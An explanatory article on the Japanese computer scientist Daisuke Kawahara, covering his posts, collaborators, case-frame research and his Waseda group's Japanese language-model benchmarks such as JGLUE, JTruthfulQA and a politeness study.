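# Daisuke Kawahara: career and work in Japanese language processing

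## Who is Daisuke Kawahara, and what posts has he held?

Daisuke Kawahara (河原大輔) is a Japanese computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can analyse, understand and produce human language. He has been a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo since April 2020. He contributes to Japanese language models mainly through his Waseda group, which builds tests for comparing them, including JGLUE, and as representative of the team that gathers training text for LLM-jp. LLM-jp is an open community of researchers and companies that has been building Japanese models since May 2023 and publishes the models, data and tools.

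A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and write. A corpus is a collection of text assembled for study or for training a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers, used to compare models. In *日本語BigBirdの構築*, a talk about a Japanese language model for long documents, Kawahara (2024) compared training a model on text and then testing it on benchmarks to studying texts at school and then sitting exams.

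Kawahara argued for gathering Japanese text in his abstract for the National Institute of Informatics' *Japanese Symposium on Open Large Language Models*. He wrote that a model must be pre-trained on a large, high-quality Japanese corpus to be strong in Japanese. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of a model's learning. The institute (NII), in Tokyo, hosts LLM-jp.

Two other researchers share his surname. Yoshinobu Kawahara works on machine learning, and Tatsuya Kawahara works on speech processing. Kyoto University's *Kawahara, Tatsuya* lists Tatsuya as a professor in its Graduate School of Informatics. He is the easier of the two to confuse with Daisuke Kawahara, who held a post in the same school from 2010 to 2020.

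### Education and posts

According to his Waseda University staff profile, *河原 大輔*, Kawahara studied electrical engineering at Kyoto University from 1993 to 1997 and took a master's course there in electronic and communication engineering from 1997 to 1999. He then entered a doctoral course at Kyoto's Graduate School of Informatics. He completed the course requirements and left in 2002 before receiving his doctorate, a common route in Japan. He received the doctorate, in informatics, in 2005.

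He was working on Japanese grammar well before that. In June 2000 the Association for Natural Language Processing, the field's learned society in Japan, gave a presentation prize to Kawahara, Nobuhiro Kaji and Sadao Kurohashi for building a dictionary of case frames from a large corpus. (A case frame is a record of which nouns a given use of a verb takes, and in which grammatical roles.) Kurohashi became by far his most frequent co-author. He had taken his own doctorate at Kyoto in 1994 and taught there afterwards, and Kyoto University's *Kurohashi, Sadao* gives his later moves, which sit beside Kawahara's like this:

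| Dates | Kawahara | Kurohashi |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | Doctoral course, Kyoto | Lecturer, Kyoto; associate professor, University of Tokyo, from 2001 |
| April 2002–March 2006 | Research associate, University of Tokyo | Associate professor, University of Tokyo |
| April 2006–September 2008 | Researcher, NICT | Professor, Kyoto, from April 2006 |
| October 2008–September 2010 | Senior researcher, NICT | Professor, Kyoto |
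| October 2010–March 2020 | Associate professor, Kyoto | Professor, Kyoto |
| April 2020 onwards | Professor, Waseda | Professor, Kyoto; from April 2023 also head of NII |

NICT is the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a Japanese state research institute. Waseda gives the English title of the Tokyo job as "research associate", but the Japanese title (学術研究支援員) is closer to "academic research support worker". Kawahara's first professorial post therefore came in 2010, eight years after he left the doctoral course.

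Kurohashi and Kawahara both belonged to the Graduate School of Information Science and Technology at the University of Tokyo. Kurohashi arrived the year before Kawahara, and both left in the spring of 2006. The published biographies give no reasons for these moves, and the dates alone are not evidence that one man followed the other.

Kawahara's joint work with Kurohashi is better documented. Kyoto University's *論文一覧*, a list of Kawahara's publications, includes papers by the two in every year from 2002 to 2010, when Kawahara was at Tokyo and then at NICT. For four of those years neither man worked at Kyoto, so "the Kurohashi lab at Kyoto" describes only part of their partnership. Some of the papers on case frames that later won them prizes date from that time.

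At NICT, Kawahara and Kurohashi extended their joint work from grammar to the reliability of online information. With Kentaro Inui, Susumu Akamine and others, they developed WISDOM, a system that collects and organises web pages on a topic to help readers judge how far to believe them. It analyses what a page claims, who published it and how it is presented. Kawahara, Kurohashi and Inui worked on the claims. Their 2008 method picks out the main statements that web pages make about a topic and shows which contradict each other. Kawahara was also in the international group of fourteen who wrote the overview of a 2009 competition in which research teams analysed sentence structure and meaning in several languages.

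He returned to Kyoto in October 2010 as an associate professor and stayed nine and a half years, his longest time in one post so far. From July 2017 until March 2025, including after his move to Waseda, he was also a visiting researcher at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project of RIKEN, another state research institute.

Kawahara began helping to develop large Japanese language models in about 2019, while still at Kyoto, before taking his chair at Waseda, according to Waseda Weekly's *The future of AI and humans* (2023). The same article introduces him as a researcher at Waseda's AI robotics institute, which the roboticist Tetsuya Ogata directs.

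Kawahara spent part of his first year at Waseda on an emergency project with 28 co-authors. They built a system that collected reports about COVID-19 from around the world, translated them into Japanese and English, and used BERT, an early language model from Google, to sort them by region and by topic (infection figures, prevention, economic policy, schools). His co-authors included Kurohashi, Yusuke Miyao and Akiko Aizawa. All four now present the work of LLM-jp, which started three years later and builds Japanese models.

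NII made Kawahara a visiting professor in April 2021, two years before Kurohashi became head of the institute and LLM-jp began, so neither can have led to the appointment. Kawahara's public researchmap profile, *河原 大輔*, which he maintains himself, still listed the post as current in January 2026.

His main position has not changed since. The National Institute of Informatics' (NII) *Kawahara Daisuke*, his entry in the national database of research grants, lists him as a Waseda professor in 2026, as does the programme for NII's *第2回オープン大規模言語モデルシンポジウム* (2026), a meeting on open language models set for 5 November 2026. The programme includes nine LLM-jp working groups. Kawahara is to speak for the corpus construction group, and Kurohashi, still head of NII, will give the overview. Kurohashi also directs the Research and Development Center for Large Language Models (LLMC), which NII set up in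 April 2024 to continue LLM-jp's work.

### Collaborators

Tomohide Shibata has worked with Kawahara for more than twenty years, on very different projects. In 2003 they analysed the spoken instructions in cookery videos. A few years later, with Keiji Shinzato and Kurohashi, they built TSUBAKI, a search engine for researchers. It let them avoid commercial search companies' caps on queries from programs, which made large experiments awkward. In 2016 Shibata, Kawahara and Kurohashi used a neural network to work out who does what to whom in a Japanese sentence. Shibata is also a co-author of JGLUE.

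Ryohei Sasano's work with Kawahara stayed closer to case frames. In 2004, he, Kawahara and Kurohashi extended case frames from verbs to nouns, and they later measured how much text the method needs. Sasano was also a member of two of the research projects Kawahara led, one that began in 2018 and another in 2021.

Kyoko Ohara and Satoshi Sekine worked with Kawahara on word meaning. Ohara works on the Japanese version of FrameNet, a dictionary that groups words by the kind of situation they bring to mind. For example, "buy" and "sell" both belong to a commercial transaction with a buyer, a seller and goods. Experts write FrameNet by hand, whereas a computer program produces Kawahara's case frames. In 2018 Ohara, Kawahara, Sekine and Inui linked the two resources through crowdsourcing, paying many online workers to each do a small part of the job.

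Sekine and Kawahara have since turned to language models. They worked with Kawahara's Waseda colleagues to test whether the politeness of a request affects a model's performance. The study won a sponsor's prize at the Association's annual meeting in March 2024. Sekine is now a project professor at NII and speaks for LLM-jp's safety group.

Kawahara's early work with Shuhei Kurita was on Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces, so a program has to find the words, label their parts of speech, and work out the structure of the sentence. Programs usually did these jobs one after another, and a mistake in the first caused mistakes in the others. In 2017, Kurita, Kawahara and Kurohashi built neural networks that do all three together. The work won the Association's paper award for 2019.

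Kurita has also joined Kawahara's more recent work on models that handle images as well as text, as has Naoaki Okazaki, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo. All three worked on LLM-jp-3 VILA, a Japanese model of this kind with its own training data. They and three co-authors also produced WAON, a large collection of images with Japanese text. The Association gave them a special committee award for WAON in March 2026, according to the Institute of Science Tokyo.

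Most of these people are in Japan, but in 2014 Kawahara also published several papers with the American linguist Martha Palmer on classifying verbs by how writers use them.

### Grants and awards

The national database lists twelve projects under Kawahara's name, including five with Kawahara as leader. They are all funded by grants from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), the main public funder of university research. Their titles show a fairly steady change in views on where a computer should get its knowledge of language.

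In the project he led from 2011 to 2014, all the knowledge came from programs that extracted case frames from a mass of web text. The team used these case frames to make its sentence analysis and its search system more accurate. His next large grant was a PRESTO award from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which he held from October 2014 to March 2018, for analysing very large bodies of text by integrating the knowledge of computers and people. From 2018 to 2021 he led a JSPS project on what words suggest as well as what they literally mean, including the emotions that go with everyday events.

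In 2021, Waseda funded a smaller project in which Kawahara added human knowledge by having five to ten online workers label the same pieces of text for sentence structure and for relations between statements, such as one causing another. He used a statistical procedure, the EM algorithm, to turn their choices into probabilities rather than settle each disagreement with a single right answer. The probabilities varied more in tasks that depended more on understanding. This is a good reason to be careful with a single "correct" label in harder tasks, though the collection was small and Kawahara planned to enlarge it.

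The large JSPS project that began in April 2021 had much the same aim on a bigger scale. It sought a general basis for language understanding that fuses computational and human intelligence. Its other members were Sasano and Jun Suzuki, who now speaks for LLM-jp's model-building group. Waseda University says the project ended in March 2025, which matches the national database's listing of 2024 as the last fiscal year, but Kawahara's own researchmap entry gives March 2024. The successor project runs from April 2024 to March 2028. Its title describes the goal as turning large language models into "large knowledge models" by integrating them with human knowledge.

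He also takes part in projects that other people lead, some of them far from engineering. He has studied emotions such as awe with the Kyoto psychologist Michio Nomura. He, Nomura and Seizaburo Ota have also tried to use machine learning to predict how funny senryu are. Senryu are short comic poems in the form of haiku.

Kawahara lists 27 awards on researchmap, many of them for talks at annual meetings. The most prominent is the science minister's commendation in the research category, which he and Kurohashi received in April 2017 for building integrated language resources for analyzing Japanese text. The Association gave their 2005 article on building a case frame dictionary automatically and gradually a paper award in March 2006 and a twentieth-anniversary award in October 2014. Kawahara, Kurohashi and three colleagues received the Maejima Award for WISDOM in March 2011.

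The article on JGLUE, by Kentaro Kurihara, Kawahara and Shibata, won the Association's top paper award for 2023.

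## What did he work on before large language models?

For about twenty years, Kawahara worked mainly on programs that identify who does what to whom in a Japanese sentence. Even the first step, splitting the sentence into words, is hard because written Japanese has no spaces between them. A program has to decide, for instance, whether ここではきもの is *koko de hakimono* ("footwear here") or *koko dewa kimono* ("kimono here").

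Then it has to find each noun's grammatical role. In English the noun before the verb is usually the subject and the noun after it the object. Japanese word order is much freer, and short particles after the nouns mark their roles: usually *ga* for the subject, *wo* for the object and *ni* for a recipient or destination. The particle *wa*, which marks the topic, hides these markers. In *bentou-wa taberu*, literally "lunchbox eat", the grammar alone does not show whether the lunchbox is the eater or the food. The sentence also leaves out the eater, as Japanese sentences often do.

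People have no trouble here because they know that lunchboxes do not eat. Kawahara's case frames record which nouns go with each use of a verb, and this gives a program some of the same knowledge.

### Building case frames

Some research institutes had written case frames by hand, but this was too expensive for the whole language. Others had extracted them from sentences that people had already analysed, but there were far too few of these to cover the millions of possible noun-verb pairs. In *Japanese Case Frame Construction by Coupling the Verb and its Closest Case*, Kawahara and Kurohashi used ordinary newspaper text instead.

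They first ran the text through KNP, a parser that works out which words in a sentence belong together. KNP makes mistakes, so they kept a link between a noun and a verb only when the sentence had one possible verb for that noun. In a check against hand-analysed text, 90.9% of all the links were correct, compared with 97.2% of those they kept.

The harder problem was that one verb can have several senses. *Tsumu* means "load" with luggage and "accumulate" or "gain" with experience. If a program puts all the nouns found with *tsumu* into one list, it will accept "load experience onto the car". But if it keeps every example separate, it cannot infer from "load luggage onto the car" and "load supplies onto the truck" that people can also load supplies onto a car.

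Kawahara and Kurohashi's solution was to treat the verb and its closest noun phrase as a unit. *Nimotsu wo tsumu* (load luggage) and *keiken wo tsumu* (gain experience) therefore begin as separate entries. "Load luggage" and "load supplies" also begin separately, although they should share an entry, so the last step merges entries that are similar enough.

The program measures similarity by looking up the nouns in a thesaurus that arranges meanings as a tree. Two nouns at depths *x* and *y* in the tree, whose nearest shared category is at depth *L*, have a similarity of 2*L*/(*x* + *y*), which is 1 if they are in the same category. The program averages this over the nouns in each role, then multiplies the result by a measure of how much the two entries' roles overlap. "Load luggage onto a car" and "load supplies onto a truck or aeroplane" score 0.83, which is above the threshold of 0.80,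 so the program merges them.

A later version of the dictionary, which Sasano, Kawahara and Kurohashi, in *The Effect of Corpus Size on Case Frame Acquisition for Discourse Analysis*, built from web pages, includes these two frames for *tsumu*:

| Sense | Subject (*ga*) | Object (*wo*) | Destination (*ni*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| load | he, driver, friend | baggage, luggage, hay | car, truck, vessel |
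| accumulate | player, children, party | experience, knowledge | none |

The first newspaper dictionary came from 4.6 million sentences, covering nine years of the *Mainichi* newspaper. Kawahara and Kurohashi tested it on 200 sentences, looking at nouns whose role isn't shown by a particle. For topics marked with *wa*, the program found the right role 96% of the time, against 91% for a simple rule that gives the noun the first free role. For nouns with a clause attached, as in "the book that he bought", the program was right 76% of the time and the rule 62%. These figures exclude cases where KNP had already misread the sentence.

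In 2009, Chikara Hashimoto and Kawahara worked on Japanese phrases that can be meant literally or figuratively, like "kick the bucket" in English. Pairing a verb with its nearest noun cannot separate the two meanings, because both use the same verb and noun. The researchers collected 102,856 web sentences containing 146 such idioms and labelled each one literal or figurative, according to Waseda University. On the 90 idioms they tested, a standard classifier was right about 89% of the time.

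In *Gradual Fertilization of Case Frames* (2014), Kawahara and Kurohashi also improved the dictionary by using a first set of frames to analyse the same newspapers again, then adding what they found.

### Settling structure and roles together

Case frames can also help determine the structure of a whole sentence. Kawahara and Kurohashi (2012), in *Deep Natural Language Processing for Improving a Search Engine using Cloud Computing*, illustrated this with two Japanese sentences that differ only in their first noun. They mean "I saw a girl swimming the crawl" and "I saw a girl swimming, through a telescope". The case frames list "crawl" with "swim" and "telescope" with "see", which indicates the verb each noun belongs with.

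*A Fully-Lexicalized Probabilistic Model for Japanese Syntactic and Case Structure Analysis* (Kawahara and Kurohashi, 2006) describes a program that parses a sentence and assigns the roles at the same time, so that this knowledge can help determine the structure. For a sentence *S*, the program chooses the combination of structure *T* and role assignment *L* with the highest probability, *P*(*T*, *L* | *S*), out of all the possible ones. It calculates this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the clauses. Each clause's probability depends on how likely the verb is in that position, how common each of its case frames is, which roles are usually filled, and which nouns usually fill them.

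For "lunchbox eat", the program compares two readings: "lunchbox" is the object and the subject is missing, or "lunchbox" is the subject and the object is missing. It chooses the first because the frame for "eat" has "lunch", "lunchbox" and "dinner" as objects, and "person", "child" and "boy" as subjects.

In *Case Frame Compilation from the Web using High-Performance Computing* (2006), Kawahara and Kurohashi used 350 processors to extract the frames for this model from 470 million web sentences. The frames covered 90,000 verbs, with an average of 34.3 frames per verb.

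The model parsed only slightly better than KNP. On 675 web sentences, it identified 87.4% of the links between phrases correctly, compared with 86.7% for KNP, a difference of 30 links out of 3,976. It was very slightly worse than KNP at linking topics to their verbs.

In a test on 215 sentences, it raised accuracy on roles from 68.6% to 78.1% for topics and from 69.0% to 78.1% for nouns with a clause attached. The older method also used case frames, so they cannot explain the gain by themselves.

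### Finding what a sentence leaves out

A zero pronoun is a subject or object that the writer leaves out and the reader has to supply. *Zero Pronoun Resolution Based on Automatically Constructed Case Frames and Structural Preference* (Kawahara and Kurohashi, 2005) used 379 newspaper articles in which people had marked every zero pronoun. The articles contained 6,602 of them, and about half of the verbs and other predicates had at least one. Around a quarter of the zero pronouns referred to nothing in the article, often because they meant people in general, like "they" in "they say".

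To find what is missing, the program first matches the sentence to a case frame and treats any empty main role as a zero pronoun. In one of the articles, a governor is standing for re-election and the Democratic Party is considering whether to put up its own candidate. The frame for "put up" has three roles: who puts someone up, whom, and for what. Only the candidate's role is filled, so the program has two gaps to fill.

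To fill a gap, the program goes through the nouns in the article in a fixed order. Kawahara and Kurohashi distinguished twenty kinds of position, such as the main clause of the previous sentence, and ranked them by how often the right noun appeared there in the marked articles. The program chooses the first noun that a classifier trained on the same articles accepts and that is similar enough to the nouns the case frame lists for that role. For the missing subject of "put up", the first noun in this order is the Democratic Party, which passes both checks and is the right answer.

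They kept 100 of the articles for testing. The program found 74.8% of the real gaps (recall), and 87.1% of the gaps it reported were real (precision). It chose the right noun 61.8% of the time.

Across both steps, the program found and correctly filled only 496 of the 1,072 zero pronouns, or 46.3%. It was also given the correct sentence structure, which a program processing ordinary text would not have. It still seems to have been an advance. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored 80.5% for detection, against 62.9% for an earlier system with handwritten case frames, though the two were tested on different articles.

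Newspapers are also unusual for this purpose, since reporters seldom write about themselves or address the reader. Bloggers do both, and often leave out the "I" or "you". In 2013 Masatsugu Hangyo, Kawahara and Kurohashi published a method that takes the author and the reader into account, according to Kyoto University's list of his papers.

### How much text is enough?

By 2006 Kawahara and Kurohashi had moved from millions of sentences to hundreds of millions, but had not shown how much the extra text helped. To find out, they and Sasano collected about 100 billion words from the web, built case frames from six samples of different sizes, and ran the same tests with each. The work took 600 processors about two weeks.

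| Text | Sentences | Verbs and other predicates | Frames for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, 9 years | 4.6 million | 71,000 | 1.9 |
| Newspapers, 20 years | 21 million | 23,000 | 14.5 |
| Web, 2006 | 470 million | 90,000 | 34.3 |
| Web, largest sample in the size study | 1.6 billion | 65,679 | 25.3 |

A dictionary's size is a poor guide to its quality. More text did not always give more verbs, at least partly because the researchers discarded rare examples and, in the size study, set a stricter limit for larger samples.

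In tests, building case frames from more text hardly improved parsing. The model scored 89.4% with frames from the largest sample and 88.5% with no frames at all. More text helped a great deal with roles and with zero pronouns, for which frames from the small samples were nearly useless. Sasano and colleagues found no sign that these gains were levelling off, even when they used all their text.

They described this as improvement up to 100 billion words. However, many of the pages were copies, and removing duplicate sentences left only about 25 billion words, which were used to build the case frames. Performance was still modest. The best score for zero pronouns on the combined measure was about 42%, again with the correct sentence structure supplied.

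### Judging information on the web

Kawahara and his colleagues also used this kind of analysis in tools for the public and for other researchers. One was the search engine TSUBAKI, which used linguistic analysis of the pages in its index. In the paper *TSUBAKI*, Shinzato, Shibata and colleagues argued that finding information was becoming so difficult that it needed quite new methods, and that people developing these methods needed a search engine to build on.

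WISDOM, a system for judging the credibility of web pages, was built on TSUBAKI. In *WISDOM*, Akamine, Kawahara and colleagues (2009) gave the example of a user who asks whether bio-ethanol is good for the environment. TSUBAKI finds the most relevant pages, usually 1,000, in a collection of 100 million. WISDOM then picks out the most frequent statements, treating different wordings of the same claim as one.

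The system finds contradictions by searching for the same statement with "not" in it, or with the verb replaced by its opposite from a list of about 2,000 pairs. On Japan's "cram-free" school reforms, for instance, it found claims that academic ability was falling and claims that it was rising.

WISDOM also sorts the pages by type of publisher, such as companies, government bodies, newspapers and anonymous individuals, and shows how opinion divides within each group. On bio-ethanol, favourable opinions were more common overall, but not in every group. Telling favourable opinions from unfavourable ones is not always easy, because a complaint such as "this camera broke three days after I bought it" contains no opinion words. The program was right 83% of the time. WISDOM also reports details about each page, such as whether it gives a contact address and how much advertising it has.

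It lets the user decide, which is sensible because a count of statements shows what is widely repeated, and that may not be true.

In *Extracting the author of web pages*, Kato, Kawahara and colleagues (2008) tried to identify who wrote a web page. Their program collected possible names from the page and ranked them by clues such as their distance from the main text. They reported a precision of over 75%, but this counts the top five candidates, which is much easier than naming the author at the first attempt.

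### Kyoto after 2010, and the change to neural models

After his return to Kyoto, Kawahara relied more on people to supply what programs could not extract. Most Japanese text labelled for meaning came from newspapers, so he, Kurohashi and Shibata began a project in 2012 to label the openings of many kinds of web documents. They also wanted to label how one statement relates to the next, for example as its cause. In 2014 Kawahara and five co-authors published a quick two-stage method for crowdsourcing these labels, and a revised method followed in 2018.

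He also worked with Kazumasa Omura and Kurohashi, using basic events to build data for commonsense reasoning. Their article on this work came out in 2023, when Kawahara was already at Waseda.

Meanwhile, neural networks were being used for more of the analysis. An early example was Juman++, a program that splits Japanese text into words and labels their parts of speech. Tolmachev and Kurohashi explained in *Juman++ v2* that the first version combined a conventional statistical model with a neural language model, which was used to assess whether a possible split made sense. That helps with cases like the footwear and the kimono, but it was slow. In *Juman++*, Tolmachev, Kawahara and Kurohashi (2018) presented a new version that was 250 times faster, and more accurate than any earlier program on the standard test texts for its dictionary. They released it as open source, and it became one of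 the widely used programs of its kind.

Larger neural models made much of the older design unnecessary. A case frame dictionary needs a parser, a thesaurus and thresholds chosen by hand, while a language model learns which nouns go with which verbs during training, without needing an explicit list. Kawahara still worked on case frames in his project of 2018 to 2021, where he used neural networks to match them to the situations in FrameNet and looked for ways to feed the knowledge in them into neural models.

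In 2022, Kawahara, Kurohashi and five colleagues presented KWJA. Like KNP and Juman++, it is a program for analysing Japanese, but it is built on a general-purpose language model.

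## How does his Waseda group test language models?

Kawahara's group at Waseda has been building Japanese benchmarks since 2022. The first, JGLUE, mostly tests whether a model can understand short texts. As models improved, the group began to test them on harder questions and to check for problems such as false answers and unsafe advice.

### JGLUE

English has had a standard benchmark for language understanding, GLUE, since 2018, and researchers later built others for Chinese, French and Korean. Kurihara, Kawahara and Shibata built a Japanese one from scratch, *JGLUE* (2022). A method that works in English may not work as well in Japanese, which mixes scripts and has different spacing and word order. Most existing Japanese test sets were translations from English, which can sound unnatural and reflect a foreign culture.

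The group worked with Yahoo Japan and used its crowdsourcing service. At release, JGLUE had five sets of items, most of them for training models and the rest for testing:

| Set | Task | Items | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARC-ja | Decide if an Amazon review is positive or negative | 198,821 | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| JSTS | Rate how similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5 | 15,497 | 0.909 | 0.916 |
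| JNLI | Decide if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 25,015 | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| JSQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph | 72,815 | 87.3% | 90.4% |
| JCommonsenseQA | Choose the right answer out of five | 11,249 | 98.8% | 84.9% |

The JSTS scores are correlations with the workers' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The models were early ones such as BERT, which the researchers trained further on each task. Kurihara and colleagues wrote that the best model equalled or beat people on every task except common sense. In their figures, people were still slightly ahead on MARC-ja and JNLI, but models were far behind only on common sense.

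To make the common-sense questions, the researchers started from ConceptNet, a database of links between everyday concepts. For example, it links "bullet train" to "station", "railway company" and "line". A worker wrote a question that only one of the three would answer, such as "What do you call a place where people get on and off the train?" Workers then added two more wrong answers, in this case "airport" and "port". Three workers tried each question, and the researchers kept it if at least two got it right. This removed about a fifth of the questions.

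The sentences in JSTS and JNLI came mostly from photo captions. Two captions of the same photo rarely contradict each other, so the researchers paid workers to write sentences that contradicted a caption. They kept a sentence if at least six out of ten workers agreed that it contradicted the caption.

This left a flaw in JNLI, because people seem to write contradictions in recognisable ways. When the researchers showed a BERT model only the second sentence of each pair, it chose the right label 65.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% for always choosing the most common label. A model can therefore gain points without comparing the sentences, though a larger model they tried did not.

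Other researchers have since found mistakes in the items. In *Enhancing the JNLI Dataset and Evaluating Model Performance on Improved Data*, Liang, Fujimoto and Fukuyori reported inconsistencies in JNLI and corrected them using a language model and manual checks. The AI company SB Intuitions publishes its own corrected copy of JCommonsenseQA.

A model can also score well by repeating answers if the benchmark's items were in the text it learned from, a problem known as leakage. On its *JGLUE* page, Yahoo Japan offers the training items and a development set for trying out models, but is holding back the test set until a public leaderboard opens. This protects the test set, but outsiders have to measure their models on the development set, whose answers are online.

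### Harder questions

By March 2023, a larger model from Waseda had reached 90.1% on JCommonsenseQA, partly because many of the wrong options were implausible. For the question "Which item of stationery is popular as a gift?", the options were a fountain pen, the outdoors, the moon, a cup and a rice bowl. The first three came from ConceptNet, which listed them as examples of beautiful things.

In *JCommonsenseQA 2.0*, Kurihara, Kawahara and Shibata (2023) used language models to suggest better wrong answers and had people check them. They trained two models on the existing questions and took five likely answers from each, leaving out the right one. Some of these would also have been acceptable, so five workers marked every option that could be right. From each model's list, the researchers kept the most likely answer that nobody had marked. For the stationery question, they kept "pencil"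 and "origami".

They also used BERT to pick the two old wrong answers closest in meaning to the right one, in this example the cup and the rice bowl, and kept those. But a pencil is also a plausible gift, so in the last step workers wrote a new question to fit the new options: "What do you refill with ink and write with?"

The new wrong answers cut the best model's score from 90.1% to 80.7%, and a smaller Waseda model's from 84.9% to 55.1%. Rewriting the questions raised the scores to 86.5% and 67.2%, because clearer questions are easier for models too. People scored over 99% on both new versions, partly because the researchers dropped questions that fewer than seven out of ten workers answered correctly. The best model still missed some easy questions, such as which noodles people dip in sauce and slurp (soba).

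The final version was only 3.6 points harder for the best model, so it was unlikely to last long. A year later, *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Kawahara co-wrote, said that benchmarks like JGLUE had become too simple to measure LLMs properly.

The group built a harder test, JMMLU, from an English collection of exam questions called MMLU. This time they used machine translation, but ten translators corrected the results and removed questions that did not work in Japanese. The group also dropped whole subjects, such as American history. Teachers at two Japanese cram schools supplied new questions on subjects such as Japanese history, geography and idioms. JMMLU has 7,536 questions in 56 subjects, and GPT-4 correctly answered a little over 70% of a large sample.

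### Truthfulness

A model that does well in exams can still hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. In *日本語 TruthfulQAの構築*, Nakamura and Kawahara (2024) built JTruthfulQA to measure how truthful models are in Japanese. They took the idea from TruthfulQA, an English set of 817 questions that some people would get wrong, for instance because they believe a superstition. Its makers removed many early questions that GPT-3 could answer reliably.

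Nakamura and Kawahara decided against translating it because the answers depend too much on knowledge from English-speaking countries. Instead, they had crowdworkers write questions in eighteen categories. Eight cover non-factual subjects, such as conspiracy theories, superstitions, stereotypes and fiction. The other ten require knowledge, mostly of Japan, in subjects such as history, law and literature. One question in the first group is whether the 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan was man-made, and one in the second is what the novelist Edogawa Ranpo's real name was (Hirai Taro).

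They started with 50 questions per category and removed any that were very short or too similar to others. Five workers looked up each answer online, and at least four had to agree that it was right. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and three Japanese models answer the questions, and ten workers judged their answers. Answers accepted by at least eight workers became examples of correct answers, and those accepted by two or fewer became examples of wrong ones. This left 604 questions.

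In the main test, six models had to answer each question in no more than 50 characters. Five workers compared each answer with the examples, and the majority decided whether it was right. Other workers answered the same questions, with and without searching the web.

| | Non-factual topics | Knowledge | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with web search | 74.1% | 76.2% | 75.0% |
| People, without search | 75.3% | 57.9% | 65.4% |
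| GPT-4 | 86.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0% | 17.7% | 43.7% |
| ELYZA | 56.4% | 14.6% | 32.6% |
| LINE | 37.8% | 16.5% | 26.0% |
| StableLM | 21.2% | 27.1% | 24.5% |
| Weblab | 17.4% | 20.1% | 19.4% |

GPT-4 was better than people at rejecting myths but much worse at facts about Japan. Its mistakes were often close to the truth. For example, it credited a famous law protecting animals to the shogun Tokugawa Ieyasu instead of a later shogun, Tokugawa Tsunayoshi. The two columns are more useful than the overall score because they show this difference.

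StableLM and Weblab, both Japanese models, beat GPT-3.5 on knowledge questions. However, the comparison is unfair to GPT-3.5. The researchers had removed as too easy any knowledge question that it answered correctly in at least three of six attempts, so the remaining questions were bound to be hard for it.

Deciding what counts as true is also hard. One person, asked whether nuclear tests cause earthquakes, answered that they sometimes can. The crowdworkers marked this wrong because the reference answer was that earthquakes are natural. But underground explosions shake the ground, so the person's answer is at least defensible. A majority of crowdworkers can be wrong, and questions of opinion, where people lost many of their points, may have no right answer.

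The results also depend on the form of the test. When the four Japanese models had to choose from a list of answers, Weblab came first and ELYZA last, the reverse of their order when they wrote their own answers. Nakamura and Kawahara also trained two models to mark answers, which is cheaper than paying workers. Both gave roughly the same ranking as the workers, but one put GPT-4 slightly ahead of people without web search.

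These scores, like those for JGLUE, are all for models from 2023 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Nakamura and Kawahara planned to study how a model's training text affects its truthfulness. Kawahara has since worked on a system that checks a model's answers against that text. *LLM-jp FactCheck*, by Kiyomaru, Deguchi and colleagues, describes the system.

### Does it help to be polite?

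Yin and colleagues built JMMLU partly to find out whether models do better when users are polite. They tested prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese, with eight levels of politeness in each. Native speakers ranked the wordings to check that the levels were in the right order. In English the politest prompt began "Could you please", the fourth level was a plain instruction, and the rudest contained an insult and a threat.

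The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one other model per language three kinds of task: summarising news articles, answering exam questions, and rating sentences as positive, neutral or negative. These are some of the exam scores:

| Politeness | GPT-4, English | Llama 2, English | GPT-4, Japanese | GPT-3.5, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (politest) | 75.8 | 55.1 | 72.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 50.5 |
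| 2 | 76.6 | 51.3 | 73.1 | 52.0 |
| 1 (rudest) | 76.5 | 28.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |

Insults usually lowered the score, but extra politeness did not reliably raise it. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best with a blunt command. GPT-4's scores varied much less than those of Meta's Llama 2.

Politeness changed the length of summaries more than their quality. The rating task measured bias, using pairs of sentences that differed in only a word or two, such as "old" and "young". The more often a model rated the two sentences differently, the more biased the researchers considered it. For Chinese sentences about age, GPT-4 gave different ratings in 5.5% of pairs with the politest prompt and 30.7% with the rudest.

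Yin and colleagues went beyond their evidence when they suggested that models reflect a human desire for respect. They used one wording per politeness level for each task, and the rudest prompts also added threats, so it is hard to separate the effect of politeness from the effects of the other changes. Much of Llama 2's sensitivity to politeness came from the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. Without that training, the model scored 54.7 with the most polite prompt and 51.2 with the rudest.

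Later studies have not found a simple rule either. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 questions, and it scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. When they repeated the test with 570 questions (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), the scores were almost the same, at 81.2% and 81.0%.

They also tested other models. Threats lowered the score of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, from 82.4% to 71.2%, but slightly raised that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026) examined 22,500 prompts and replies and likewise found that the effects of politeness depend on the language and the model. This supports the 2024 study's main result that no level of politeness is best everywhere.

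### Questions about things that do not exist

Many companies connect a language model to a search tool, which finds relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Researchers have often tested it with Wikipedia or news articles, but a model has probably been trained on these and may answer without using the retrieved documents.

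Li, Ohagi and colleagues (2025) avoided this leak in *実在しないエンティティや出来事に関する合成文書を用いたRAGベンチマークの構築* by using documents about things that do not exist. The team, from SB Intuitions and Waseda, included Kawahara and Shibata. They had a language model imitate real encyclopedia entries, product reviews and company rules, as well as spoof news stories from a satirical website. The benchmark had 161 invented documents and 561 questions.

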